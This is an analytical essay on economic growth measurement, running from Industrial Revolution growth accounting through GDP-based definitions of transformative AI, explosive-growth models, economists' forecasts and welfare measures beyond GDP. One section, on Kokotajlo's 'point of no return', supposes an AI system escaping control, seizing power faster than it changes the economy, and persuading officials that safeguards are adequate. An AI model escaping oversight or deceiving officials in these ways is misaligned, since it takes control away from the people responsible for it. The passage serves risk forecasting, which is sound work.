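Most people worked outside the modern sector, which *Are We Living in the Middle of an Industrial Revolution?* (1997) puts at perhaps a tenth of the labour force in 1830. *Industrialization* (Crafts, 2014) reports that textiles, metals and machine-making together employed 13.4% of workers in 1851, fewer than domestic service and distribution.

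The growth of cotton output also overstates British consumers' gains, because much of the cloth was exported. Between 1815 and 1840, exports of cotton textiles rose more than fivefold while their price fell by about half relative to the price of imports. Five times as much cloth therefore bought only about two and a half times as many imports. Real GDP counts the extra cloth as British output, but foreign customers received much of the benefit through lower prices. Harley concludes that British consumers gained from cheaper cloth at home and very little from the export boom.

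### The objection that averages hide the change

Berg and Hudson (1990), in *Rehabilitating the Industrial Revolution*, argued that Crafts had missed the Industrial Revolution by looking for it in the national growth rate. Some of their objections concern the data. The sector weights rested partly on occupations in burial records, which rarely give the work of women and children. Peter Lindert, who helped compile those figures, warned that they could be wrong by as much as 60% even for large groups such as industry and agriculture. Crafts's sample of industries left out food processing, metal wares, chemicals and engineering. He had no direct evidence of output for most services, so he assumed that they had grown in line with population before 1801. Berg and Hudson expected such errors to make growth look too slow, because small new firms left few records.

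Their other objection, which better data would not answer, is that a national total can grow slowly while the economy changes completely. British output of woollen textiles rose by 150% over the eighteenth century, a modest rate of about 0.9% a year. But Yorkshire's share rose from about 20% to 60%, which implies that production increased 7.5-fold there and by only a quarter in the rest of the country. Yorkshire's clothiers had new products, new sources of credit and new ways of organising work, none of which is visible in the national figure.

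Berg and Hudson also rejected dividing the economy into a small modern sector and a stagnant traditional one. Cotton manufacturers ran steam-powered spinning mills while also employing handloom weavers who worked at home. Metalworkers in Birmingham developed new alloys and hand tools without any powered machinery. Economists who count only mechanised factories as innovative will therefore underestimate innovation.

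Berg and Hudson's strongest evidence against using growth rates to detect industrial revolutions came from Crafts's comparison of seven European countries. Crafts had found that only Britain and Hungary had a prolonged rise in the trend growth of industrial output while they industrialised. Germany and Russia did not, though nobody doubts that industry transformed them. Berg and Hudson concluded that either the figures were nearly worthless or the trend growth rate was the wrong measure to use.

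In their 1992 reply, Crafts and Harley conceded that Britain's growth between 1750 and 1850 was unprecedented, and that industrial change had altered the social structure, family life and saving. They denied only that new manufacturing technology had made the whole economy leap forward within a generation. They estimated that productivity improvements added about a third of a percentage point to annual growth in national income before about 1825.

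Peter Temin, another economic historian, later argued that if innovation had been confined to cotton and iron, Britain should have exported those goods and imported most other manufactures. But it also exported pottery, soap, stationery and much else. Crafts and Harley answered with a model of British trade. In the model, the growing population needed more imported food than cotton exports could pay for as cotton prices fell, so industries with old methods had to export more as well. The model shows that the exports are compatible with narrow innovation, but it does not show that innovation was narrow.

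Later research has not confirmed the prediction that better data would raise measured growth. For 1800–1830, the reconstruction by Broadberry and colleagues shows slightly slower growth than Crafts and Harley found. New employment figures did support the critics on one point. Industry already employed about a third of all workers in 1759, more than historians had assumed, so the later rise in industrial output came more from productivity and less from extra workers. Crafts accepts this but finds that industrial productivity still grew more slowly than writers before the 1980s had claimed. These findings do not affect Berg and Hudson's point about regions and working methods, which did not depend on the growth rate.

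### A rise that took decades to see

The new figures do show a large change, provided that the period is long enough.

| | Real GDP growth per year | Growth in output per hour worked |
|---|---|---|
| 1700–1760 | 0.7% | 0.3% |
| 1760–1780 | 0.9% | 0.0% |
| 1780–1800 | 1.5% | 0.5% |
| 1800–1830 | 1.6% | 0.3% |
| 1830–1856 | 2.4% | 1.1% |
| 1856–1873 | 2.4% | 2.1% |
| 1873–1913 | 1.9% | 1.1% |

By 1830, GDP growth had more than doubled since the early eighteenth century, but mainly because more people were working. Output per hour was growing no faster than before James Watt patented an improved steam engine in 1769, so an economist with these figures could reasonably have concluded that the new machines made little difference to the economy as a whole. Over the next forty years, growth in output per hour rose to about eight times its pre-1760 rate, and after slowing in the 1870s it was still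 about four times that rate.

Output per head should also be compared with what it would have been without the Industrial Revolution. Crafts notes that in the early eighteenth century, population growth above about 0.5% a year pushed wages down because farmland was limited. After 1800 the population grew at nearly three times that rate, yet income per person still rose a little. The economic historian Joel Mokyr reckoned that without the Industrial Revolution, GDP per person might have been 20% lower in 1830 than in 1760. If so, new technology prevented a fall in living standards decades before it raised them much.

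Differences of a few tenths of a percentage point between periods in the table may not be real. Crafts considers the estimates of hours worked unreliable, and an alternative set by Hans-Joachim Voth implies that output per hour fell between 1760 and 1800. The acceleration after 1830 is much larger and is supported by better sources, including usable census data on occupations from 1841.

Missing prices are a harder problem because, as with the price of light, the historical price indices mostly omit what people gained when a new product replaced an old one, and no one can now collect the missing data. But we can calculate how large the error would have to be to close the gap of 1.1 percentage points a year between the old and new growth rates for 1800–1830. If new and greatly improved goods made up 10% of spending, statisticians would have to have overstated their price growth by 11 percentage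 points every year, or about 27-fold over the three decades. The error Nordhaus found for lighting was about 3.6 points a year. The new estimates therefore probably miss some growth from unrecorded quality improvements, but they are unlikely to miss a surge as large as the one Deane and Cole found. This calculation covers only goods already on sale, so it leaves out how much people valued being able to travel by train at all.

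### Steam, electricity and information technology

Growth accounting can also estimate how much a single technology contributed to growth. *Steam as a General Purpose Technology* (Crafts, 2003) does this for stationary steam engines and railways in Britain, and compares the results with Stephen Oliner and Daniel Sichel's estimates for computers, software and communications equipment in the United States.

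| | Percentage points added to yearly growth in labour productivity |
|---|---|
| Steam, Britain, 1760–1800 | 0.01 |
| Steam, 1800–1830 | 0.02 |
| Steam, 1830–1850 | 0.20 |
| Steam, 1850–1870 | 0.38 |
| Steam, 1870–1910 | 0.21 |
| Information technology, United States, 1974–1990 | 0.68 |
| Information technology, 1991–1995 | 0.87 |
| Information technology, 1996–2001 | 1.79 |

When Crafts published the steam estimates in a journal in 2004, the last two were somewhat higher, at 0.41 and 0.31 points.

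Each contribution has two parts. One is the growth of the new equipment per worker, multiplied by the share of national income that the equipment earns. The other is the saving from making the technology cheaper or more efficient. Between 1760 and 1800, steam horsepower per worker grew by 4.3% a year, but steam engines earned only 0.1% of national income, so the extra engines added 0.004 percentage points to growth. Between 1830 and 1850, railway capital per worker grew by 22.8% a year and earned 0.6% of national income, so the extra capital added 0.14 points.

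Steam's contribution was small for so long because the early engines were expensive to run. In 1830 steam engines supplied no more power than waterwheels did and made up about 1.5% of the capital stock. Watt's engine had cut the coal needed for a given amount of power by more than half. High-pressure engines cut it by more than half again, but cotton mills could not use them profitably until better boilers appeared in the 1840s. Steam's largest effect on productivity therefore came about 80 years after Watt's patent.

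Crafts puts the delay between the first commercial power stations and electricity's main boost to American growth at about 40 years. The size of that boost is harder to isolate. ITIF (2018), a technology policy think tank, cites an estimate that electricity and the internal combustion engine together accounted for 30% of American productivity growth between 1899 and 1941. ITIF considers this too low, because the economists who made the estimate could analyse only some uses of the two technologies.

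Growth accounts suggest that there was less of a productivity paradox than the economist Robert Solow implied in 1987, when he remarked that computers were visible everywhere except in the productivity figures. Sytsma treats the surge of the late 1990s as the end of that paradox, but information technology already supplied half of yearly productivity growth between 1974 and 1990 (0.68 of 1.36 percentage points). Total growth was low because everything else contributed so little. In *The Solow Productivity Paradox in Historical Perspective*, Crafts likewise finds that information technology's contribution was already large by historical standards before 1995.

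The comparison somewhat favors computers, because American statisticians adjust computer prices for quality, whereas Crafts measured steam engines by their horsepower. Crafts estimates that this adjustment adds a little under 0.2 percentage points to the contribution of information technology, which is too little to explain the gap between it and steam. The estimates also leave out indirect benefits, such as better factory layouts or the growth of industrial cities around railways. They do not show how much slower growth would have been without each technology, because investors would have put their money into something else, such as canals.

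## Using GDP to define and forecast transformative AI

Economic historians already knew that an industrial revolution had happened when they looked for it in the growth figures, whereas some AI forecasters use a growth rate to define the revolution they expect. *Against GDP as a metric for timelines and takeoff speeds* (Kokotajlo, 2020) discusses two such definitions that other researchers had widely adopted.

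The first definition, from the AI forecaster Ajeya Cotra, is software that would cause "a tenfold acceleration in the rate of growth of the world economy" if people used it wherever it was profitable. World output grows by roughly 3% a year, so the threshold is about 30%, at which output doubles in less than three years. Because the definition assumes profitable use, a technology can qualify even if people adopt it slowly, but nobody could check directly against published figures whether it does.

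The second definition concerns takeoff, the period in which AI goes from having little effect on the world to transforming it. Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, calls takeoff slow if world output doubles over a four-year period that ends before the first one-year doubling begins. If output grew by 10%, 15%, 25% and 30% in successive years and then by 100%, takeoff would be slow, because output would have more than doubled (by a factor of 2.06) in the first four years. If growth went straight from 3% to 100%, takeoff would be fast.

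These thresholds appeal to forecasters partly because people can apply them, and bet on them, without agreeing on what intelligence is. *AI Economy Roundup Spotlights 15% GDP Per Capita Bet and Growth Outlook* (EconoTimes, 2026) describes a wager on whether, by the end of 2033, US real GDP per person will rise within one year to at least 15% above its previous peak. The economist Arnold Kling read the odds as four to one against. Trammell and Korinek (2023) note in *Economic Growth under Transformative AI* that people on both sides of the debate about AI risk also use the potential for rapid growth as a proxy for the potential to do harm, and consider this reasonable.

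### Extrapolating ten thousand years of growth

GDP also has a long history that forecasters can extrapolate. David Roodman fitted a model to estimates of world output over the past ten thousand years, and its median projection reaches infinity in 2047. The projected growth is hyperbolic, meaning that the growth rate rises as output rises. If one doubling takes 100 years, the next 50, the next 25, and so on, infinitely many doublings fit into 200 years. Output cannot become infinite, so the projection must fail by 2047. Kokotajlo calculated from the same projection that growth would reach Cotra's threshold around 2037, but thought Roodman would probably agree that nobody should forecast AI this way.

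A feedback loop plausibly explains the historical pattern. For most of history, more output supported more people, and more people had more ideas about how to raise output. Economists have used this feedback to explain why population growth sped up over a million years. It weakened when rising incomes stopped leading people to have more children, and growth in the most advanced economies has been roughly constant since. Some people conclude that hyperbolic growth is over and that transformative AI is therefore very unlikely. Others expect machines to take the place of the extra people and restart the feedback.

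Extrapolating past GDP growth cannot settle when transformative AI will arrive. Kokotajlo compares using GDP trends to predict AI with using global temperatures to predict how much fossil fuel people will burn, since growth would be an effect of AI progress, not its cause. The extrapolation also treats two different processes as one if Trammell is right that early growth mostly meant more people consuming the same necessities and later growth mostly meant new kinds of goods.

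### From smooth curves to smooth AI progress

Over the past two centuries, real GDP in the leading economies has grown steadily, even as electrification, mass production and computing spread. Some forecasters infer that whatever kept growth steady will continue to do so, and that AI will therefore advance gradually rather than in a sudden jump. Wentworth's *What Do GDP Growth Curves Really Mean?* reports that people call this appealing to the "god of straight lines". Wentworth expected a fairly sudden jump but had considered the straight line good evidence against it.

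Wentworth changed this assessment after studying how statisticians calculate real GDP. Wentworth argues that the real GDP curve would look smooth even after a massive jump in AI, because prices from after the jump would give most of the weight to whatever had stayed expensive, even if that was only paintings by the old masters.

The argument about later prices does not apply to chained series such as US real GDP. Whether a jump in productivity would show up in a chained series depends on how much people spend on the affected goods beforehand and how readily they substitute them for others. Suppose productivity in one group of goods rises a thousandfold over ten years and nothing else improves. With CES preferences and workers who can change industries freely, real GDP would grow at the following average rates over the decade.

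| Initial share of spending | Elasticity 0.5 | Elasticity 1 (constant shares) | Elasticity 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.2% a year | 0.7% a year | 27% a year |
| One third | 8% a year | 26% a year | 79% a year |

Wentworth's conclusion holds in the top left of the table. A thousandfold advance in goods with a 1% share would add a fifth of a percentage point to growth, too little to distinguish from an ordinary good decade. The conclusion fails when the affected goods have a large share. Jones and Tonetti estimate that tasks people could do remotely at a computer make up about a third of GDP. If AI made a third of the economy a thousand times as productive, the curve would bend sharply even at an elasticity of 0.5. Growth would be 23% in the first year and 1.3% in the tenth, although productivity in the affected goods would double in both years.

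As in the brass economy, the curve would still be a poor measure of the size of the advance. At an elasticity of 0.5, the thousandfold advance multiplies real GDP by 2.18, and an infinite advance would multiply it by 2.25.

The table also weakens the original argument from straight lines. Earlier technologies could improve suddenly without disturbing the GDP trend because each one affected a small part of spending, as cotton did in Britain. Steady growth in real GDP is therefore poor evidence that individual technologies advanced steadily. It is better evidence about GDP itself, since nothing in two centuries has affected enough of the economy at once to break the trend. Whether AI will break it depends on how many kinds of work AI can take over and how quickly, which past growth rates do not show.

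### Whether decisive events would come first

Kokotajlo's separate objection would apply even if real GDP measured output perfectly. People who forecast AI to reduce its risks need to know when they will lose most of their ability to reduce those risks, which Kokotajlo calls the point of no return. It could come when an AI system with goals that conflict with human interests escapes control, or years earlier, when people make a mistake they cannot correct.

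Both this point and faster growth would result from advances in AI, but not necessarily from the same ones. Each would also follow the relevant advance after some delay. To claim that the two will arrive together, someone would have to show that they need similar abilities and have similar delays. Kokotajlo gives several reasons to expect the point of no return first:

- Speeding up the world economy requires AI that is cheaper than human workers across many jobs. A single system that costs a million dollars a day to run could be too expensive for that and still be the power behind a political faction.
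- Companies need years to design products, build factories and displace established competitors. Political and military takeovers can be quicker, and Hernán Cortés conquered Mexico in two years.
- An AI system might only have to persuade officials that existing safeguards are adequate, which many respected people would already be saying.
- Rival superpowers might keep their best AI secret, so that it had little effect on the economy.

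Kokotajlo also points to European colonialism, which is a good example of power shifting before growth rose. By 1700 European states ruled most of the Americas, the Philippines and the East Indies and controlled the oceans, but growth in world output did not pick up noticeably until around 1850. As Kokotajlo accepts, colonialism is a weaker guide to AI because it has no clear counterpart to a technology that escapes its makers' control.

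According to Kokotajlo, Christiano still expected growth to accelerate first, because AI products take much less time to develop than earlier products did. Companies could deploy each generation widely and raise output in the months or years before a much better one appeared. Matthew Barnett, another commenter, supported Kokotajlo with evidence from economic history. Major technologies usually arrive well before the productivity growth they cause, and output can fall at first while businesses pay to reorganise.

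Regulation could lengthen the delay. The forum post *Extreme GDP growth is a bad operating definition of “slow takeoff”* considers a world in which governments keep powerful AI out of sectors such as housing and medicine, so the technology is impressive but people are not much richer. A commenter asks which statistics would have shown computers replacing typists, given that GDP did not.

As an alternative to Christiano's test, Kokotajlo, in *Against GDP as a metric for AI timelines and takeoff speeds*, the version of the essay on the Center on Long-Term Risk's website, proposes looking at conditions in the period before the point of no return. Takeoff is slower to the extent that:

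1. smaller failures give people warning,
2. the important AI systems differ from one another,
3. people are widely alarmed about the risks,
4. many groups share the leading capabilities, and
5. the world is already changing in strange and rapid ways.

This test and Christiano's could give different results in two scenarios. In the first, useful AI takes years to spread, so everyone has plenty of warning while growth stays at 3%. By the time the products have spread, far more powerful systems exist, and growth leaps to 300%. In the second, a government combines its country's computing centres to build a single system that is as capable as a person and costs $10,000 for each hour of thought. The system quickly outmanoeuvres its opponents, but for years it is too expensive to transform the economy, so growth rises gradually after the decisive event.

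The five conditions describe more directly than GDP what safety researchers care about, but two forecasters could easily disagree about whether the conditions had been met. Kokotajlo accepts this, and would rather make a relevant definition more precise than keep one that is precise but irrelevant.

We cannot yet tell from growth figures who is right. *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy* (Carollo, Crane and colleagues, 2026), a Federal Reserve staff paper, found that AI had caused a boom in data-centre investment but so far had only a small effect on aggregate productivity growth. We would see this whether AI's effects were going to be modest or large effects were still to come. Trammell and Korinek make the same point about theories in which AI first automates research, which predict little advance warning in economic statistics.

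### Robots that build robots

The case for explosive growth starts from the fact that a company can build another machine in weeks, while another worker takes about two decades to grow up. Production today needs both, so adding machines without adding workers brings smaller and smaller gains. If machines could do everything workers do, the supply of workers would no longer limit those gains.

Suppose there are K robots, and each can produce A robots a year or other goods that take as much work. Output is then

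Y = AK

If people save a fraction s of output by using it to build more robots, they add sAK robots a year. Dividing by the existing number of robots, K, gives the growth rate:

g = sA

If the saving rate is 20% and each robot can build one robot a year, output grows by 20% a year without any further technical progress, ignoring wear. If engineers improve the robots so that each can build two a year, growth doubles to 40%. With wear included, the growth rate is sA − d, where s is the saving rate, A is the number of robots each robot can build in a year, and d is the rate at which robots wear out. Steady improvement in A therefore makes the growth rate keep rising.

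Trammell uses animals to estimate how high A could go. Some intelligent animals, such as octopuses, can multiply 250,000-fold in a year. With a saving rate of 20%, robots that multiplied as fast would raise the growth rate to well over a million times today's. Trammell regards 250,000 as a lower bound, because each octopus egg has to build a whole octopus alone, while robots could divide the work across a specialised supply chain. Raw materials might run short before robots multiplied this fast, though Trammell cites research suggesting that robots could reach roughly this speed first.

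Another argument depends on the speed of machines rather than on robots multiplying. If machines could do everything people do a hundred times faster, they could fit the next thousand years of economic history into ten. But some research may have to proceed one experiment at a time, and machines might change the course of history instead of just speeding it up. Growth would also be a hundred times faster only if people could otherwise have kept up today's growth rate for a thousand years, which is far from certain.

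Both arguments need an assumption about preferences. The formula g = sA treats output as one good, but a real economy has many, and robots may increase the output of some faster than others. If preferences are homothetic, a general expansion of the robot workforce raises output of everything people want. Otherwise, spending can shift to goods whose output robots increase slowly, and growth can slow as it did in Trammell's two-good economy, even though the robots are as productive as before. Spending could also shift to goods whose output robots increase unusually fast, so growth might be higher than the formula implies.

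### What has to be automated

Trammell and Korinek worked out which kinds of automation would produce explosive growth. They set no growth threshold for transformative AI, and define it as AI that makes capital a close enough substitute for labour that capital alone can drive growth. In the models they review, this generally requires an elasticity of substitution between capital and labour above one. The evidence suggests that the elasticity is at or below one today. Trammell and Korinek report that tests for an approaching growth explosion still found little sign of one in data up to 2025.

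Machines might become able to build other machines while people are still needed to make consumer goods. The effect on consumption then depends on the elasticity of substitution between capital and labour in making those goods. If it is below one, labour continues to limit consumption, however many machines there are. If it is exactly one, the production function is Cobb-Douglas, and consumption grows at α, capital's share of income, times the growth rate of capital. If that share is one third and the stock of machines grows by 30% a year, consumption grows by 10% a year and workers still receive two thirds of the income from making consumer goods. Trammell and Korinek treat this as a special case, because the result would not hold if the elasticity were slightly higher or lower.

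Land and other natural resources cannot multiply. If they keep a constant share of income, growth under full automation settles at

g = (growth of technology) / (resource share)

Resources receive less than 5% of income today. If their share were 5% and every other input could accumulate, technology that improves by 1% a year would produce growth of 20% a year. Growth would be about 1.5% a year if only capital, which has a one-third share, could accumulate. Resources would eventually stop growth if nothing could replace them, but Trammell and Korinek think this is a long way off. People use less than one five-thousandth of the solar energy that reaches the Earth's surface.

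Automating research alone has less certain effects. More research effort speeds up discovery, but each discovery makes the next one harder to find. In the standard model, growth explodes only if the first effect is stronger than the second. In one estimate for the whole American economy, the first effect is only a third as strong as the second. If so, automating research would raise long-run growth only from a third of the population growth rate to half of it. The ratio of the first effect to the second may be about 5 for semiconductors and above 1 for software, so growth could explode if progress in those fields were enough to drive research everywhere else. Faster research could also lead sooner to machines that automate production.

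### Trammell's odds

In the 2026 essay, Trammell estimates a roughly one in three chance that some good in fixed supply will permanently limit growth before it reaches ten times today's rate. Possible bottlenecks include raw materials, natural beaches, historical artefacts, clear routes for fast private travel, parts of government and the human touch.

In the remaining two thirds of cases, machines automate everything, or at least enough goods that can replace the rest. For these cases Trammell's central estimate is the octopus rate, but the middle half of the distribution runs from ten times today's growth rate to a trillion times. A quarter of the two thirds therefore falls below ten times. The chance that growth never exceeds ten times today's rate is then

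1/3 + (1/4 × 2/3) = 1/2

Trammell's median forecast for peak growth is about ten times today's rate, the same multiple as in Cotra's definition. Trammell thinks full automation is more likely than not, but gives only even odds that growth will ever exceed that rate. Regulation and slow adoption might also hold growth back for twenty or thirty years, delaying the peak.

### Lower forecasts

Published forecasts for the next few years and decades vary widely. *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence* (2026) collects several of them, and the table adds the fastest scenario from Korinek and colleagues.

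| Forecast or scenario | Growth |
|---|---|
| Daron Acemoglu, MIT economist | GDP 1.25% higher after ten years (midpoint of a range) |
| Goldman Sachs | GDP 7% higher after ten years |
| Extreme scenario of Korinek and colleagues | 15% a year by 2030 |
| Scenario with artificial general intelligence | 18% a year |
| Leopold Aschenbrenner, AI forecaster | 30% a year or more by the end of the decade |

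Acemoglu's figure is low mainly because of its assumptions about technology. The calculation multiplies the share of work that AI can help with by the savings on that work. *Scaling Laws for Economic Productivity* (2025) repeated it with larger time savings, taken from experiments in which each year of progress in AI models cut the time needed for professional tasks by 8%. The paper also assumed that automating a suitable task is always profitable. With these changes, the same method gave productivity growth of about 20% over ten years. Neither version accounts for AI that speeds up research or takes on entirely new tasks.

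The most detailed survey is by Karger, Kuusela and colleagues (2026), in *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*. Between October 2025 and February 2026, they asked 69 economists and several other groups to forecast US growth, first as they expected it and then on the assumption of rapid AI progress. In the rapid scenario, by 2030 AI systems surpass people at most cognitive and physical tasks, as cheaply and reliably as people do them now. The median forecasts of annual real GDP growth were:

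| | Expected, 2025–29 | Rapid AI, 2025–29 | Expected, 2045–49 | Rapid AI, 2045–49 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Economists | 2.5% | 3.3% | 2.5% | 3.5% |
| AI experts | 2.5% | 3.7% | 3.0% | 5.3% |
| Highly accurate forecasters | 2.5% | 3.7% | 2.5% | 4.0% |
| General public | 2.4% | 3.5% | 2.8% | 4.5% |

The economists gave the rapid scenario a 14% chance. Even if it happened, their median growth rate for the late 2040s would be far below Cotra's threshold. By that test, most of them expect that machines better than people at most tasks would not have transformed the economy by then. They were unsure of the growth rate, with a typical 80% range of 1% to 7%. They attributed their low forecasts to slow adoption, an ageing population, political conflict and shortages of chips and power, according to *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, a summary by the Forecasting Research Institute, which ran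 the survey.

Answers may also depend on how researchers ask the question. Korinek and colleagues asked 10,980 American adults what AI would be able to do, how widely people would use it and how much time it would save. When they put the median answers into their model, GDP in 2030 was about 8% higher than it would be without AI, or well over one percentage point of extra growth a year. When Karger and colleagues asked members of the public about growth directly, the median answer was 2.4%, about the same as growth in recent years. People may doubt that AI's new abilities will raise output as quickly as the model assumes, or they may not have worked out what their beliefs about AI imply for growth.

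Forecasts for the next year or two treat AI mostly as a source of spending. Large banks expect US growth to slow from 2.6% in 2026 to between 1.9% and 2.5% in 2027 because growth in AI investment is passing its peak, according to 凤凰网's *华尔街集体预警* (2026), a Chinese summary of a Bloomberg report. Econbrowser's *FT-Booth Survey* (2026) reports that macroeconomists expect growth to continue and consider a collapse in AI spending the most likely cause of the next recession. GDP could therefore fall because companies stopped building data centres, even while AI was improving.

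### Disagreements about technology and about the index

The economist Tom Cunningham has argued that forecasters mostly agree about economics and disagree about how capable AI will become. Karger and colleagues reached the opposite conclusion. When they combined economists' forecasts for 2030, differences between AI scenarios accounted for only about 5% of the total variance in GDP growth, and the other 95% was variation within scenarios.

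The 95% includes both disagreement among economists and each economist's own uncertainty about ordinary booms and recessions. The 5% share of the variance was almost bound to be small, because the rapid scenario had a 14% chance and raised expected growth by only about one percentage point. If forecasters had expected rapid AI to bring growth of 30%, the split would have been very different. The survey does show that many economists would not raise their growth forecasts much even if they were convinced that AI would advance rapidly.

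Their reasons concern adoption, institutions and scarce inputs, which affect how much the economy can produce. Acemoglu and *Scaling Laws for Economic Productivity* differ about technology, and whether robots will be able to do all physical work is also a question about technology. Kokotajlo and Christiano disagree about the order of events. None of these disputes has much to do with how statisticians weight goods. Over ten years of moderate growth, spending patterns change too little for the choice of weights to explain why one forecast is many times as large as another.

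The index matters much more for explosive growth. Two forecasters could agree on how quickly robots could expand output of every good and still expect very different growth rates because they disagreed about what people would buy. This is partly why Trammell's range for growth after full automation is so wide. After 25 years at 30% a year, real GDP would be about 700 times as high, and nobody knows whether people that rich would want more of the same goods or new ones. Some of the survey's most optimistic respondents doubted that US GDP would still be a relevant indicator in such a world.

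Trammell's one in three chance of a bottleneck mixes the two kinds of question. A shortage of raw materials would limit what factories could make. Beaches, artefacts and human company would limit growth only because people chose to spend their money on them. Trammell points out that if governments banned paid human work and the renting of beaches and artefacts, that spending would move to goods that robots make, and real GDP growth could explode. People would be worse off, because they could already have bought those goods but preferred the things that were banned.

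## Alternatives to real GDP as a measure of progress

Some economists have tried to improve real GDP, for example by adding the value of free products, as GDP-B does, or by correcting growth for rising incomes. Other proposals depart further from real GDP, and they measure such different things that two of them can give different results and both be correct.

| Measure | Question | Data needed |
|---|---|---|
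| Consumption-equivalent welfare | How much consumption would make up for living in one country or year instead of another? | Real consumption, hours worked, inequality, death rates |
| Lifetime utility, from the value of a statistical life | How much better is it to be alive than it used to be? | What people pay to avoid small risks of death, interest rates, how much people discount the future |
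| GDP at old prices | How large would today's output look at an earlier year's prices? | Today's quantities and an old price for every good |
| Today's basket at future costs | How many times over could a future economy buy what people buy now? | Today's purchases, their future prices, future total spending |
| Energy use | How large is the economy physically? | Fuel and electricity statistics |

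Another option is to use a dashboard of indicators instead of a single number. Jakobsdóttir and Sturgeon (2026), in *Countries Need to Look Beyond GDP*, welcome a new United Nations framework that offers one. A dashboard doesn't require anyone to weigh health against income, but it cannot rank two futures if each is ahead on some indicators.

### Adding leisure, inequality and length of life

Jones and Klenow (2010), in *Beyond GDP?*, imagine someone who will live for a year as a random person in some country, without knowing whether they will be rich or poor, or whether they will survive the year. They then calculate what fraction of American consumption would make this person indifferent between a random life in the United States and one in the other country. Expected utility is

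V = e × (ū + ln c + v(ℓ) − ½σ²)

where e is life expectancy, c is average consumption, v(ℓ) is the utility from leisure, and σ is the standard deviation of the logarithm of consumption, a measure of inequality. Death counts as zero, and the constant ū sets how much better than death an ordinary year is. Inequality lowers V because an extra dollar is worth less to a rich person than to a poor one.

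In 2000, French GDP per person was 70% of the American level and consumption per person was 66%. But the French lived to 79 and worked 1,591 hours a year, while Americans lived to 77 and worked 1,836 hours. The Gini index for consumption, on which 0 means complete equality and 100 means that one person consumes everything, was about 25 in France and 37 in the United States. Under the log-normal distribution that Jones and Klenow assume, these figures correspond to values of σ of about 0.45 and 0.68. The inequality term is then 0.10 for France and 0.23 for the United States, and the difference is worth about 14% more consumption. Longer lives and more leisure also add more than ten percentage points each, which brings French welfare to 97% of the American level.

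Hong Kong and Singapore both had about 82% of American GDP per person, but welfare was 90% of the American level in Hong Kong and 44% in Singapore. Most of this gap in welfare arises because Singapore invested so much of its output. The welfare index covers a single year, so it leaves out the consumption that this investment would make possible later.

By the same method, falling leisure and rising inequality each lowered American growth of 2.0% a year by about 0.2 percentage points between 1980 and 2000, while longer lives added 1 percentage point. Bunker (2016), in *Looking beyond GDP when measuring welfare*, reports that the later, published version found welfare growth of 3% a year from the 1980s to the mid-2000s, compared with 2% for income. At those rates, living standards double in 24 years instead of 36.

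These corrections are large, but the calculation still starts from real consumption. Trammell points out that it therefore has the same problem with non-homothetic preferences, as do the human development index and the genuine progress indicator. In the economy of food and string quartets, the index would eventually rank the world without quartets higher. The problem matters little when comparing France with the United States in the same year, because people in both countries can buy nearly the same goods, but much more when comparing 1940 with 2024. The index would count antibiotics to the extent that they lengthened lives, but it would count most new goods only through their effect on real consumption.

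### Deriving utility from risks to life

Trammell and Jones (2026), in *When GDP Misleads*, use the value of a statistical life (VSL) instead of real consumption. The VSL is the money people would give up per unit reduction in their risk of death. For example, Pethokoukis (2026), in *Measuring human welfare in the Age of AI*, supposes that workers want an extra $1,000 a year to take a job that kills one more worker in every 10,000. Together, 10,000 workers would receive an extra $10 million for one additional expected death. The VSL is therefore $10 million, though no individual has agreed to die for that sum.

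Choices about risks to life reveal information that other choices don't. Suppose one person's yearly utility is ln c and another's is ln c + 10. They would make the same saving and investment decisions, but doubling consumption would raise the second person's utility by a much smaller proportion, because that person already valued life highly. Only their willingness to risk death would distinguish them. Erdil's imaginary gambles between living in different years would give similar information. Nobody can offer those gambles, but people accept small risks of death every day.

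The derivation has four steps.

1. Let W be the utility a person expects from the rest of their life, with death counted as zero, and let u′ be the utility of one more dollar of spending now. A small extra risk of death, ε, costs the person εW, and a payment of m dollars is worth mu′. The person is indifferent when mu′ = εW. The VSL is the payment per unit of risk, so

   VSL = m/ε = W/u′

2. Rearranging gives W = VSL × u′. The growth rate of a product is the sum of the growth rates, so

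   growth of W = growth of VSL + growth of u′

3. Nobody can observe u′, but saving decisions show how fast it changes. A dollar saved at an interest rate i becomes 1 + i dollars next year. If the person discounts next year's utility at a rate ρ, the rate of time preference, they will adjust their saving until u′(now) = u′(next year) × (1 + i)/(1 + ρ). So u′ grows at a rate of about ρ − i. Economists call this the Euler equation.

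4. Combining the last two steps gives

   growth of W = growth of VSL + ρ − i

The last two terms correct for the VSL being measured in dollars. A person might pay more for safety because life has become better, or because they have become richer and an extra dollar matters less to them. If the interest rate is 5% and the rate of time preference is 1%, an extra dollar loses about 4% of its value to the person each year, so the VSL has to rise by more than 4% a year before we can conclude that life is improving. The correction can also work the other way, as Trammell notes in *Utility Growth and the VSL*, an earlier essay on the method. New goods might raise the value of an extra dollar by more than they raise utility, in which case the VSL would fall even though people were better off.

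Trammell and Jones assume that people can buy annuities that pay extra interest equal to their risk of dying. In the third step, this exactly cancels the effect of the risk that savers die before they can spend their savings.

The formula needs no deflator. Three percent inflation adds 3 points to the growth of the VSL in dollars and, if lenders expect it, 3 points to the interest rate, so the two cancel. During the 1940s, the American VSL rose by 10.6% a year in current dollars and the interest rate was 1.5%. After subtracting inflation, the figures were 5.2% and −3.9%. With a rate of time preference of 1%, both pairs give growth in lifetime utility of 10.1% a year. Even a large error in the price index wouldn't change the result, because it would affect both terms equally. Statisticians therefore don't have to measure how much better this year's phones are, or what a free encyclopedia is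 worth. The VSL includes these things, along with cleaner air and political freedom, if they make people value staying alive more.

### American lifetime utility since 1940

Trammell and Jones found that American lifetime utility may have risen more than fivefold since 1940. The conventional method implies that it roughly doubled. This method puts real consumption into a fixed utility function, such as u = ln(c/1000), under which a life on $1,000 a year is no better than death. If consumption grows by 2% a year for 84 years, from $7,000 to $37,000, utility rises from 1.95 to 3.61.

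They used two series for the VSL. One joins estimates by the economists Dora Costa and Matthew Kahn, based on the wages of young men in risky jobs between 1940 and 1980, to the US Department of Transportation's 2024 figure of $13.7 million. The other assumes that the VSL rose in proportion to income. For the interest rate, they added one percentage point to the yield on Treasury bills, because investors accept a low yield on bills in return for safety and convenience. Their preliminary slides of March 2026 give these average yearly rates for the wage-based series, with a rate of time preference of 1%:

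| | VSL growth | Interest rate | Growth in lifetime utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1940–1950 | 10.6% | 1.5% | 10.1% |
| 1950–1960 | 3.2% | 3.1% | 1.1% |
| 1960–1970 | 11.5% | 5.2% | 7.4% |
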